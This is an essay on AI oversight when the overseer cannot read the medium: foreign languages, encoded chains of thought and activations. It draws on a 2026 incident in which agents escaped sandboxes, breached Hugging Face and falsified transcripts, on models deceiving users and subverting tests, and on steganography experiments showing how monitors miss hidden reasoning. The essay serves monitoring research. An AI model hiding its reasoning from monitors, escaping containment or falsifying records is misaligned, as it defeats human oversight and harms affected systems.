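# Overseers that cannot read the medium the overseen system works in

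## What an overseer does, and where reading comes in

Overseeing an AI system means finding out what it has done or is about to do, and stepping in when that is unacceptable. The overseer may be a person, another AI model, or a person working with one. The work nearly always involves reading something, such as an answer, a plan, a log of commands, or a program. Sometimes the overseer has all the material but cannot read it, because it is in, for example, an unknown language, machine code, or the lists of numbers that a neural network computes with.

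Lawmakers as well as engineers rely on oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, tried to pin down what that involves. On their definition, people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. They have only human overseers in mind. In practice the first reader is now often a monitor, a model or program that reads another system's reasoning or actions and flags problems. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one frontier model checking another as the typical arrangement. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government research body.)

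### What oversight is for

Some oversight happens while developers are still building the system. A language model learns part of its behaviour by writing answers for a judge to score, and training then makes highly scored kinds of answer more likely. The judge's verdicts can be "labels, reward signals, or critiques" (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*). If the judge mistakenly scores a bad answer highly, the model learns to produce others like it.

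Once the system is at work, somebody has to approve what it produces. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the user of an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, must give permission for its actions, check its choices and foresee the consequences while trying to get a job done. AI companies have a large volume of work to approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

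Overseers also look for misbehaviour. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a model that read other models' reasoning caught them subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users, and giving up when a problem was too hard. The company later used a monitor to check its own staff's use of coding agents. According to the trade publication IT Brief Australia, the monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity and went to human reviewers, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking bad behaviour. Those reviewers therefore saw at most about one in ten thousand, and only the monitor read the rest.

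Sometimes the harm has already happened and an overseer has to find out how. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days on site working out what the agents had done. Their evidence, as Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, was a message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning.

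### What there is to look at

A language model is a program that continues text. When a user requests a contract, the model writes it one word or word fragment at a time. The finished text is its output, which is all that most users see.

Many current models write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text, before they answer or act. The model uses it like rough paper in an exam, restating the problem, trying an approach, dropping it and trying another. This text is useful to an overseer because it can show a plan before anything has happened, or give the reason for an action that looks innocent by itself. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

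To choose each fragment of text, a language model converts the text so far into vectors, or long lists of numbers, and transforms them through many layers. These vectors are called activations, or the model's internals. A researcher with access to the model can print them, but the printout contains only many decimals for each word, so overseers need tools to interpret it. One of the simplest is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on examples to detect a single property in the vectors. Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, reports that developers are starting to use such probes in some products, but that more advanced methods are still too immature for broad safety-critical use.

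An overseer can also monitor the model's actions (the commands it runs, the files it changes, the messages it sends) without seeing its reasoning. This works best when the action itself shows that something is wrong, as when an agent copies a password file to an outside server. It works less well for a small edit to a large program, which may be a repair or sabotage and looks the same in the log either way. Taylor therefore treats monitoring actions as the minimum for oversight, but not enough by itself.

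AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability roughly as how well all this evidence together lets an overseer tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Of the four materials, output and chain of thought are usually in a human language, an engineer can follow most logs of actions, and nobody reads vectors. The readable materials may not stay readable. OpenAI's researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they grow more intelligent (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

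### Five steps, and a contract in Georgian

Suppose a purchasing manager at an English furniture company reads only English. The company wants to buy walnut from a supplier in Georgia, who will sign only a contract in Georgian. The two sides have agreed on the terms, and the manager has them on one page in English: the price, monthly delivery, payment within 60 days, and a one-year term. A language model drafts the Georgian contract from that page, and the manager must approve the draft before the company signs.

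The manager has twenty years' experience of supply contracts, knows exactly what the two sides agreed, and has the whole afternoon free. But Georgian has its own alphabet, so the manager can't sound out the words in the draft or guess at familiar ones, and can recognise only the layout, clause numbers and digits. Suppose clause 14 renews the contract automatically for five years, which nobody agreed to.

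One act of oversight, this one included, breaks into five steps.

1. Get access to the material. The manager needs the whole draft, in the version that the company will actually sign.
2. Parse it. To parse is to turn the marks on the page into statements whose truth or merit someone could then judge, such as "the buyer shall pay within 60 days of delivery".
3. Understand what those statements claim or do. Clause 14 may look harmless until a reader puts it beside the clause that lets the supplier raise the price at each renewal.
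4. Compare that with a standard, which for the manager is the page of agreed terms.
5. Act on the verdict: sign, send the draft back, or refuse.

Parsing a text is different from understanding it, but the two are easy to confuse because a fluent reader does both at once. A Georgian schoolteacher reading the draft can parse every sentence and may still miss what clause 14 will do to the price in the third year. The manager would see it at once if he or she could read the sentences.

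Investigators are familiar with trouble at the first step. Henry recounts that, at OpenAI, METR could not query the model chiefly involved in the break-in, and judged that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The manager's draft is complete and genuine, so the manager gets past the first step but is stopped at the second.

The later steps still seem to take place, since the manager can turn the pages, hold the draft next to the agreed terms, and sign. But suppose the model could have produced either of two drafts with the same layout and the same digits, one faithful and one with the renewal clause. Let *s*(*x*) be whatever the manager gets out of a draft *x*. The verdict can depend on the draft only through *s*(*x*), which is the same for both drafts, so both are equally likely to be approved. If one draft in twenty contains the bad clause, so will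 one in twenty of the approved drafts and one in twenty of the rejected ones. More care at steps four and five cannot change that proportion, because the manager has no information at those steps that distinguishes the two drafts.

A manager who cannot read the draft can usually still catch some errors. If the number 60 appeared nowhere in it, the manager would have good reason to send it back. But if 60 did appear, the manager could not tell whether it was the days allowed for payment, the days of notice for cancelling, or a penalty in percent. Training the model on the manager's scores would reward the features the manager can see, such as the right digits and a tidy layout.

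An overseer who can read the material but fails at a later step has more to work with. A manager who could parse clause 14 but was unsure of its legal effect could copy out the sentence and ask a lawyer about it. A manager who could not read the document would have to hand over the whole thing, because they could not pick out the sentence to ask about.

A Google DeepMind test for chains of thought involves a problem similar to the manager's. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores each text from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility is whether a person with the same languages as the user, working without tools, can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. In one example, the user asks in English for the hypotenuse of a right triangle, and the model works out the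 answer, 5, in flawless German. The text gets 4 for coverage because all the reasoning is there, and 0 for legibility because the intended reader can't follow it. The legibility score also drops when a text in the right language is convoluted, so it mixes parsing with understanding, but the contract case depends on the difference between what a text contains and what a given reader can take from it. The German example was artificial. On hard problems that they had solved, the five models tested averaged above 97% for legibility, though DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese.

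Broader accounts of oversight tend to take the second step for granted. Gaube and colleagues describe a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and give three preconditions for monitoring: the right information is available, the overseer notices the relevant cues, and the overseer interprets them correctly. They treat interpretation as weighing cues, which prior beliefs, experience and bias can distort. They don't list parsing separately. In hospital radiology, one of their main examples, they hardly need to, since a senior radiologist auditing diagnoses can read a scan. They do warn that giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do so creates an illusion of control. The manager's signature would fit that description. Bodkin and colleagues call approval of AI-written research code without comprehension "meaningless". They are mostly concerned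 with people having more code than they have time to go through, but the signature is equally meaningless when the manager can't read the alphabet.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the field's name for the problem of overseers who cannot keep up. It is a more ambitious aim than the catching and investigating described so far. Taylor distinguishes it by its need for techniques robust enough to train superhuman systems.

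The term goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes the problem as "how to ensure safe behavior even given limited access to the true objective function". In its example, an office-cleaning robot would ideally be rewarded according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. That would take too long to do for every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The robot can satisfy those by sweeping the mess under a rug. One remedy the paper discusses is to let the robot see its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts and learn from the quicker signals the rest of the time. The user in this example can tell a clean office from a dirty one but doesn't have time to inspect every attempt.

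Six years later, the emphasis had moved to ability. Bowman and colleagues define scalable oversight as supervising AI systems that may be better than people at "most skills relevant to the task at hand". Their experimental design, called sandwiching, comes from a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts, let the participants use the model as best they can, and measure the result against what experts know. Bowman and colleagues describe the participants as understanding the task but "missing some crucial skills or knowledge".

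They tried this on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One came from specialised exams on subjects the participants knew little about. The other was about short stories of some 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and the participants had five. In both cases they could question an unreliable AI assistant by chat. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided. The result is encouraging for people who lack knowledge or time, but the questions, the stories and the assistant's replies were all in English, which the participants could read.

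Theorists make a similar assumption in mathematical form. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the standard setting as one in which a function encodes what people really want, and this function is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. In early work, the human could solve only problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in time that grows moderately with the size of the problem, while the AI could solve problems in the far larger class PSPACE. The hope is that checking is easier than solving. Someone who could never complete a hard sudoku can still check a completed one row by row. But they must be able to read the digits, and theorists assume without comment that the human judge has this ability.

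Bodkin and colleagues credit the early papers on scalable oversight with anticipating AI output "beyond human comprehension". That seems too generous to the 2016 paper, whose overseer only lacks time. Stretching either definition to cover the manager, by counting Georgian as a skill relevant to the task or the unread draft as limited access to the true objective, hides a practical difference. Bowman's participants did better with an assistant because they could read its replies and check them against each other and against the question. If an assistant criticised the contract in Georgian, the manager couldn't read the criticism either. If it wrote in English, the manager could follow the criticism but would still have no way to tell whether clause 14 contained what the assistant said it did.

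## Four ways an overseer can fall short: facts, skill, time and parsing

An overseer who approves the Georgian contract with the renewal clause still in it may have lacked any of four things: facts, skill, time, or a decoder. A decoder is whatever parses the medium, which may be the overseer's own knowledge of Georgian, a program, or another model. A remedy for one shortage often does nothing for the others, so it helps to know which was missing.

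### Six people who might approve the draft

Suppose the company sends the draft to a Georgian lawyer but forgets to enclose the page of agreed terms. She reads clause 14 without trouble but lacks a fact, namely whether the two firms agreed to that kind of renewal. Many firms do, so she assumes these two did and approves the clause. Researchers who study debate between AI models deliberately create the same gap when they withhold a passage from the judge.

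A Georgian schoolteacher who has the terms may also let the clause through, because he lacks the skill to interpret legal language and a clause that takes effect only together with two others. The lawyer now has the terms, but with forty contracts to clear before lunch she lacks time and may skim the page that clause 14 is on. A reader who has the time but whose mind wanders at the thirtieth contract is in much the same position. The purchasing manager has the terms, twenty years' experience and a free afternoon, and lacks only a way to read the contract.

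There are also mixed cases, such as partial parsing. A sales assistant with a phrasebook picks out "five", "year" and "renew", but can't tell whether the sentence means that the contract renews or that it doesn't. The assistant knows that there are gaps in what they understood.

In false parsing, the reader wrongly believes they have understood the material. For example, *mama* is the Georgian word for father. If a draft in Latin letters named the supplier's *mama* as guarantor, an English reader would feel sure it meant the supplier's mother and, unlike the manager, would not know to ask for help.

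*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a formal reason why a person who misreads gets no warning. Mahran describes an evaluator by the inputs it can tell apart. Like the manager with the two drafts, an evaluator has no basis for judging two inputs differently if they look the same to it, and the same limit applies to its reports about itself. So when an evaluator that sees too little approves something, the approval doesn't reveal the problem.

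People who are wrong about what an AI did give unreliable feedback for training it. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling evaluators' beliefs so that developers can interpret their feedback correctly. This might make the *mama* reader's feedback usable, if somebody knew about the mix-up. It would help little with the manager's feedback, because the manager has formed no belief about what clause 14 says.

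### Supplying one thing at a time

An evaluator can find out what an overseer lacks by supplying one kind of help at a time. The test uses contracts whose right verdicts are already known. The overseer judges one batch unaided, then gets a different kind of help with each further batch: the relevant facts, several times as much time, a faithful translation, or the training that an expert gets. Training has to come last because its effects would carry over to later batches. The help that brings accuracy up to standard is what the overseer was missing. The lawyer who never received the page of terms reaches that standard once given it, and the manager does so with a translation.

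A translation also corrects the *mama* reader, so accuracy alone can't distinguish false parsing from a missing decoder. It helps to ask the overseers how sure they are before they see the translation, because only the manager will admit to guessing.

Some overseers lack two things. For a new clerk who knows neither Georgian nor contracts, neither a translation nor a course in contract law helps much alone, but the two together may be enough. A thorough test would try every combination of the four kinds of help, including none, which makes sixteen conditions. The translator must also restate the text without explaining it. If the translation of clause 14 includes a note that the price could double by the third year, the translator has supplied skill as well.

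Improvement with extra time is the hardest result to interpret, because a reader can sometimes use the time to build a decoder. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They trained one model to track a coin through a series of flips, writing "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Other models, which had never seen this code, read its notes and had to give the coin's final state. When the researchers forced these readers to reason for longer before answering, the readers got more information from the notes and more often stated what Sun and Moon stood for, because they had used the time to break the code. An overseer who improves with time may therefore have been unable to read the medium at the start, so it is worth checking how they used the time, as the researchers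 did here. A little more reasoning was enough to work out two code words, but an afternoon would not be enough for the manager to learn Georgian.

The test requires correct answers and a faithful translation, and both usually come from someone who can already read the medium. When nobody can, researchers have to use artificial cases in which they planted the content themselves.

### Usable information

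Informally, the test measures how much a text improves a particular reader's answers. The usual mathematical measure of information, which goes back to Claude Shannon, is how much a text narrows down the answer for someone with unlimited computing power, regardless of who actually reads it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaced that reader with one whose computing power is limited.

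Let *X* be the text and *Y* the answer to some question about it. Let *V*, which they call a predictive family, be the set of all the methods that a class of readers could use to turn a text into a forecast. Each method *f* takes a text *x*, or no text at all (written ∅), and gives a probability to every possible answer. The forecaster then pays a penalty of −log₂ of the probability that *f* gave to the right answer *y*. Certainty in the right answer costs nothing, 50% costs 1 bit, and 10% costs 3.3 bits. The entropy for that family is the lowest average penalty that any of its methods can reach:

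*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*), over all *f* in *V*

Usable information is the amount by which having the text lowers that penalty:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

If *V* contains every possible method, this is Shannon's measure again. The difference shows up once *V* contains only what real readers can do. Xu and colleagues take a message and its encrypted version under RSA, a cipher in which anyone may know the key for encrypting and only the recipient has the key for decrypting. Encryption destroys nothing. A reader with unlimited computing power could encrypt every possible message with the public key and see which one matches. So the encrypted version has exactly as much Shannon information about *Y* as the original, whatever *Y* is. But no real reader without the private key could get through that search. If *V* is the set of ordinary ways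 of reading language and *t* is decryption, then

*I*ᵥ(*t*(*X*) → *Y*) > *I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) ≈ 0

Decrypting or translating a text creates usable information for a limited reader, even though neither adds anything to what the text contains. This can't happen in Shannon's theory, which has a theorem called the data processing inequality: processing a text cannot increase its information about anything else.

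Overseers mostly make decisions, such as whether to sign, and seldom issue probabilities. Anwar and colleagues also point out that comparing language models by the probabilities they assign is brittle. They therefore replaced the penalty with a utility *u*(*y*, *c*), which is how good it is to decide *c* when the truth is *y*. Let *X* now be whatever the reader has already, and *Z* the extra text whose value is in question. For a class *V* of readers, each with a way *d* of reaching a decision,

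*U*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) = highest average of *u*(*y*, *d*[*x*, *z*]), over all *d* in *V*

*I*ᵥ(*Z* → *Y* | *X*) = *U*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*, *Z*) − *U*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

In their example, *Z* is in French and the readers in *V* understand only English, so *Z* may contain a lot of Shannon information but no usable information. They wanted to define a steganographic gap, which is how much more useful a text is to a reader who knows a code than to one who doesn't.

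To apply the calculation to the contract, suppose that half of a large batch of drafts renew automatically, and an overseer must judge whether a given draft does. A guess is right 50% of the time. Say that, given the text, someone who reads Georgian is right 90% of the time, someone with a phrasebook 60%, and everyone else still 50%.

| Reader | Right answers with the text | Usable information, in accuracy | Usable information, in bits |
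|---|---|---|---|
| Reads Georgian | 90% | 40 points | 0.53 |
| Has a phrasebook | 60% | 10 points | 0.03 |
| Neither | 50% | 0 points | 0 |

The last column assumes that readers honestly report 90%, 60% or 50% confidence in every answer. The phrasebook improves accuracy over guessing by a quarter as much as knowing the language does, but the gain in bits is only about an eighteenth as large, because forecasts close to 50% earn very little credit under the logarithmic penalty.

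The choice of utility matters even more when bad cases are rare. If only one draft in twenty has the renewal clause, approving everything is right 95% of the time, while the Georgian reader is right 90% of the time on either kind of draft. Measured by accuracy, the text has no usable information for this reader, who would score better by ignoring it. But if signing a bad contract costs the company twenty times as much as sending back a good one, and a needless rejection costs 1 unit, then approving everything costs an average of 1 per draft, rejecting everything costs 0.95, and following the Georgian reader costs about 0.2. The text is now worth about 0.75 per draft. Misbehaviour by AI systems is often rare and expensive too, so measuring only accuracy can hide a reader's usefulness.

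How much usable information a document holds also depends on the question, so it makes little sense to call a document unreadable without saying for whom and for what purpose. Anwar and colleagues encoded models' reasoning with Rot13, which replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet and leaves digits unchanged. A reader without the code could still use the text about as well as before to predict the answers to the problems, many of which were arithmetic. But the encoding removed most of the information the same reader could use to tell whether the text contained remarks showing that the model knew it was being tested, because such remarks are in words. The manager is in a similar position with the digits in the contract.

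A reader can gain nothing from a text they parse perfectly well, for example because they already know the answer. In one of Anwar and colleagues' experiments, a small model gained more from lightly encoded reasoning than a larger model gained from the original, because the small model did so badly without any reasoning to read. One therefore has to check how well a reader does without the text before concluding that they can't parse it.

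False parsing needs a further adjustment. Neither measure can fall below zero if the class includes readers who can ignore the text, because both credit the class with its best method, but somebody who misreads with confidence doesn't ignore the text. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a pointwise version of the measure, which scores a single text and can be negative. If a reader gives each of two answers 50% beforehand and is 90% sure of the wrong one after looking at the draft, the penalty rises from 1 bit to 3.3, so the draft was worth −2.3 bits to that reader. Good readers will also have some negative scores, since they are sometimes wrong. The manager's scores would average around zero, but if a confident reader's average is negative over many texts, false parsing is the first thing to suspect.

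### Earlier classifications

Gaube and colleagues, who leave parsing out of their preconditions for monitoring, also list what gives overseers the capacity to intervene: authority and access, skills, willingness, awareness of the situation, and coordination with other overseers. They use "skills" to mean the domain knowledge needed to carry out an intervention, which the manager has. The manager's problem would have to count as poor awareness of the situation, where it would look the same as not having paid attention. Unlike the four shortages, their list does cover somebody who reads clause 14 and understands it but is afraid to object, which is a problem of willingness.

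Mahran considers only which inputs an evaluator can tell apart, which requires less than parsing them. A manager with a simple program that reports that two Georgian drafts differ in clause 14 can tell the drafts apart but still not know which one to sign. Mahran acknowledges that drawing a distinction is necessary for doing a task but not sufficient. A system that merely copies its input separates every input from every other "whatever it understands". Usable information is a better measure for overseers, because seeing a difference helps them only if they know which answer it supports.

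*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) comes closest to a classification by parsing. A safety case is a step-by-step argument that a particular AI system probably won't cause a catastrophe. An argument based on reading a model's chain of thought fails if the model encodes its reasoning there, which Schulz thinks could happen in three forms. In linguistic drift, the model has developed its own way of expressing things that reads like an unknown language. In steganography, the text reads as normal, but the real reasoning is hidden in details such as the choice between synonyms. In alien reasoning, the words are familiar but the concepts are foreign to human thought, so the reader is like a layperson looking at a proof in very abstract mathematics.

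Schulz separates steganography, linguistic drift and alien reasoning with two questions. The first is whether readers can tell that something is happening in the text that they don't understand. If they can't, it is steganography. If they can, the second question is whether they would understand the reasoning if the model spelled it out as clearly as possible. It is linguistic drift if they would, and alien reasoning if they wouldn't. The categories can overlap, since a model could hide alien concepts inside normal-looking text.

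Asking whether a clear restatement would help is the same as applying the translation test. Linguistic drift is therefore a missing decoder, and alien reasoning is missing skill, though nobody can teach that skill if no human expert can follow the concepts. Steganography corresponds only roughly to false parsing. Readers can be unaware that they are missing something even when nobody has hidden anything, as with *mama*. Schulz's questions would classify that case as steganography, but the rules of the prediction markets Schulz set up on when each form will appear exclude reusing words in a constructed language. It seems better to treat false parsing as the wider category, since it can result from a hidden message or from ordinary words whose meanings have changed.

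Schulz's scheme doesn't include missing facts or missing time. That is reasonable for a list of things that can happen to a text, but the scheme therefore has no category for an overseer who had readable material and never looked at it.

### Unread and unreadable

Something like that happened before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Until then OpenAI had concentrated such monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents, but these agents were part of a research evaluation.

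The company made that estimate itself, about a system it revised and expanded after the event, and checking it was outside the scope of METR's investigation. The estimate is still plausible because the models reasoned in English, and OpenAI describes them as "highly explicit" in their chain of thought about their attempts at deception. A monitor that could read English would have had ample evidence. OpenAI's remedy is to extend monitoring to every workload in which a model has access to tools, with the aim of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. This makes sense for text that went unread, but it would have changed very little if the models had reasoned in a code that the monitor couldn't parse.

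The outside investigators were mainly short of time. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or word fragments). Even if each were only a million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than thirty working years to read them all. The three investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits. The agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. If so, more time would have restored accuracy, but nobody ran the comparison.

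The investigators also had some trouble with parsing. Snippets of reasoning were difficult to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. METR could only partly parse some passages, and its paraphrases use angle brackets to mark where it isn't sure what the original meant. There was also a case of false parsing, in which the investigators at first took the term PHASEONE in the agents' messages and reasoning for a phase of a project. They learned only during their third visit that it was an agent's name. "Phase one" is ordinary English, so they had no reason to doubt the wrong reading.

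Some evidence reached OpenAI in readable form and still didn't lead to action in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and mentions an alert from a security monitoring tool on 27 June. A better decoder doesn't help when people can already read a warning but fail to work out what it means or act on it.

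Neither report mentions anyone examining the models' internal vectors, and Henry found that the words "activation" and "interpretability" never occur in METR's 91 pages. Henry says of the main model involved, "It looked unreadable because it went unread." But Henry also concedes that the tools for reading an episode like this one are young, which seems to be the larger obstacle.

Starting a monitor earlier might have been enough for the chain of thought, but a monitor could not have read the vectors until someone built a decoder that worked on them.

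### Is parsing just another skill?

One could object that a missing decoder is only an extreme lack of skill. People learn both Georgian and contract law through years of study. The mathematics of usable information supports the objection, since it does not distinguish parsing from other kinds of thinking. Xu and colleagues say that extracting helpful features from an image's pixels creates usable information in the same sense as decrypting a message does. A lawyer's note on the effect of clause 14 would also create usable information in this sense. Parsing also comes in degrees, as the phrasebook reader shows, and the models in the coin experiment used reasoning to decipher a code they had never seen.

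But a person can have one of these abilities without the other. The schoolteacher can read Georgian but doesn't know contract law, while the manager knows contract law but can't read Georgian. A translation lets the manager judge the draft without teaching them anything about contracts. The translator also doesn't need to know what the manager will want to ask, whereas a lawyer's note addresses particular questions. Someone who can't read an encrypted letter lacks the key, which is closer to a missing fact than a missing skill because it is a string of digits that anyone could type in. If the code is weak enough, what the reader lacks is the time to break it.

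Both answers can be right, because they describe different things. Parsing is the step at which the overseer gets stuck, and skill, facts and time are what somebody would have to supply. Knowing the step is more useful for designing oversight, because an overseer stuck there may get nothing from the material, which is much worse than getting a little. If 101 people with phrasebooks each judged a draft with 60% accuracy, and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. If the 101 people got nothing from the text, the vote would be right 50% of the time. In practice the phrasebook group would do worse than 98%, because people who use the same phrasebook tend to make the same mistakes.

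## Human languages the overseer does not speak

Unlike most other unreadable media, an unfamiliar human language already has competent readers. An overseer who cannot read it can pay for a reader or a translation. The furniture company, for example, could hire one of the millions of people who read Georgian. People who read the language can also go back later and find out what the overseer missed, so there is good evidence of what happens when hardly anybody on duty can read it.

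### Facebook in Myanmar

Social media moderators oversee people, not AI systems, but they go through the same five steps, ending with a decision to remove a post or leave it up. For years, most of the people who reviewed Burmese posts for Facebook couldn't get past the second step, parsing. According to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), the company had one Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014, a contractor in Dublin, and about four in 2015, when 7.3 million people in Myanmar were using the site. That was about one reviewer for every 1.8 million users. At first, the reviewers in Manila who handled posts from Myanmar spoke English but no Burmese. One person who worked there recalled that when the team couldn't understand possible hate speech, they answered "I don't know the language" and left it to Facebook.

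Facebook's menus, including the form for reporting a post, were in English, which most people in Myanmar don't speak. A consultant who advised the government told Reuters that officials had to translate posts into English before Facebook could act on them.

In 2017 some 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, fled a military crackdown in Myanmar. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded the next year that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", and that the company's response, though recently better, had been "slow and ineffective" (both quoted in Euronews (2018)). The mission did not determine how much violence the posts had caused and asked for an independent study. In August 2018 Reuters and researchers at Berkeley found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims still on the site. Almost all were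 in Burmese, and some had been there for six years. Posts stay up unless somebody removes them, so Facebook in effect approves any post that nobody there can read.

Language doesn't explain all of this. Activists and researchers had warned Facebook since 2013, in meetings and talks at its own headquarters, and the company later admitted it had been too slow to respond. In one case, activists complained for six weeks about a post that called an aid worker a traitor, which Facebook had refused to act on because the user had flagged the photograph and not the comment above it. According to the UN's *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), the mission itself reported a post about a human rights defender four times, while commenters under the post were calling for him to be killed. Each time, Facebook replied that the post broke no rule. It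 is hard to tell from outside whether the reviewer had misread the post, misjudged it or never looked at it.

Facebook hired people to review content from Myanmar. About 60 were doing so by June 2018, and in November a spokesperson told Frontier Myanmar, for *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy*, that there were 99 Myanmar-language experts. Of the hate speech that Facebook acted on in Myanmar, the share it had found before any user reported it rose from 13% at the end of 2017 to 63% in the third quarter of 2018, when it acted on about 64,000 items (Facebook (2018)). These percentages cover only the posts Facebook caught, so they don't measure how many it missed.

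The company also commissioned a review from BSR, a non-profit that advises businesses on human rights. Most of the people consulted for BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) thought Facebook's rules were adequate but poorly enforced. They wanted reviewers who knew Myanmar's politics, religions and conflicts as well as its language. In the terms used for the Georgian contract, they wanted skill as well as a decoder, because a reader who understands every word can still miss a slur or a veiled threat. Local organisations had been supplying both without pay. When Mark Zuckerberg credited Facebook's systems with catching inflammatory messages in 2017, six of these groups replied, "We believe your system, in this case, was us."

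Software was a poor substitute for Burmese-speaking reviewers at the time. Facebook's automated systems had trouble with Burmese script because of how its fonts were rendered, and people told BSR they doubted there was enough translated Burmese to train better ones. Reuters used Facebook's translation feature on a post that called for killing every "kalar", a slur for the Rohingya. The English version was "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Facebook said it used a different system to detect hate speech, but a reviewer relying on that translation would have approved the post.

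Hiring people who can read the language removed one obstacle, but others remain. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) followed 232 hateful Facebook posts found between August 2025 and July 2026. After a month, 57% had been deleted, either by Facebook or by the people who posted them. The group reported the remaining 100, and Facebook accepted three of the reports. Most of the rejections arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after the report. The group suspects, but can't show, that a timer closed these cases without anyone assessing them. If so, Facebook had people who could read the posts but didn't have them review these reports.

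### Models as readers

A company that can't hire readers for every language may use a model as its judge. One way to test such a judge is to give it the same material in several languages and see whether its verdict changes. Fu and Liu tested five models this way in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), using five tasks and 25 languages. They measured agreement between languages by Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all the verdicts match and 0 when they match no more often than by chance. The average was about 0.3, and agreement was worst for languages with little text available for training. Larger models were not reliably more consistent.

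If a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and says yes half the time in every language, its verdicts in two languages would match 50% of the time by chance alone. A kappa of 0.3 means they match 65% of the time, which is three tenths of the way from 50% to 100%. In the other 35% of cases, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so the judge's average error rate across the two languages is at least 17.5%. It could be much higher, because the judge can also make the same mistake in both languages. The models in that study are old, and current ones may well do better.

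Inconsistent verdicts don't show which step went wrong. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of parsing. It gave models mathematics problems in English and nine other languages and had them reason in English each time. Only the language of the problem changed, so any loss of accuracy must come mainly from reading it. Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, solved 90.2% of a set of 500 problems in English, 89.6% in French, 74.2% in Telugu and 50.4% in Swahili. The newer Qwen3-8B, trained on text in 119 languages and dialects, solved 94.6%, 94.4%, 90.2% and 71.4% in the same four languages. So even fairly small models now read many languages well, though Swahili was still well behind. These scores probably overstate how well the models would read a threat or a contract clause, because much of a mathematics problem is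 in digits and symbols that don't change with the language.

Few studies have tested safety monitors on reasoning in languages other than English. A monitor that catches sabotage in English reasoning might miss it in Telugu, and the figures for mathematics don't show whether it would. Researchers could easily set up an experiment to find out. They could plant misbehaviour in transcripts, have competent people translate them, and compare how often the same monitor raises an alarm on the originals and the translations. Anwar and colleagues' Rot13 experiment was a step towards this, but it used a cipher rather than a human language.

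### Why reasoning changes language

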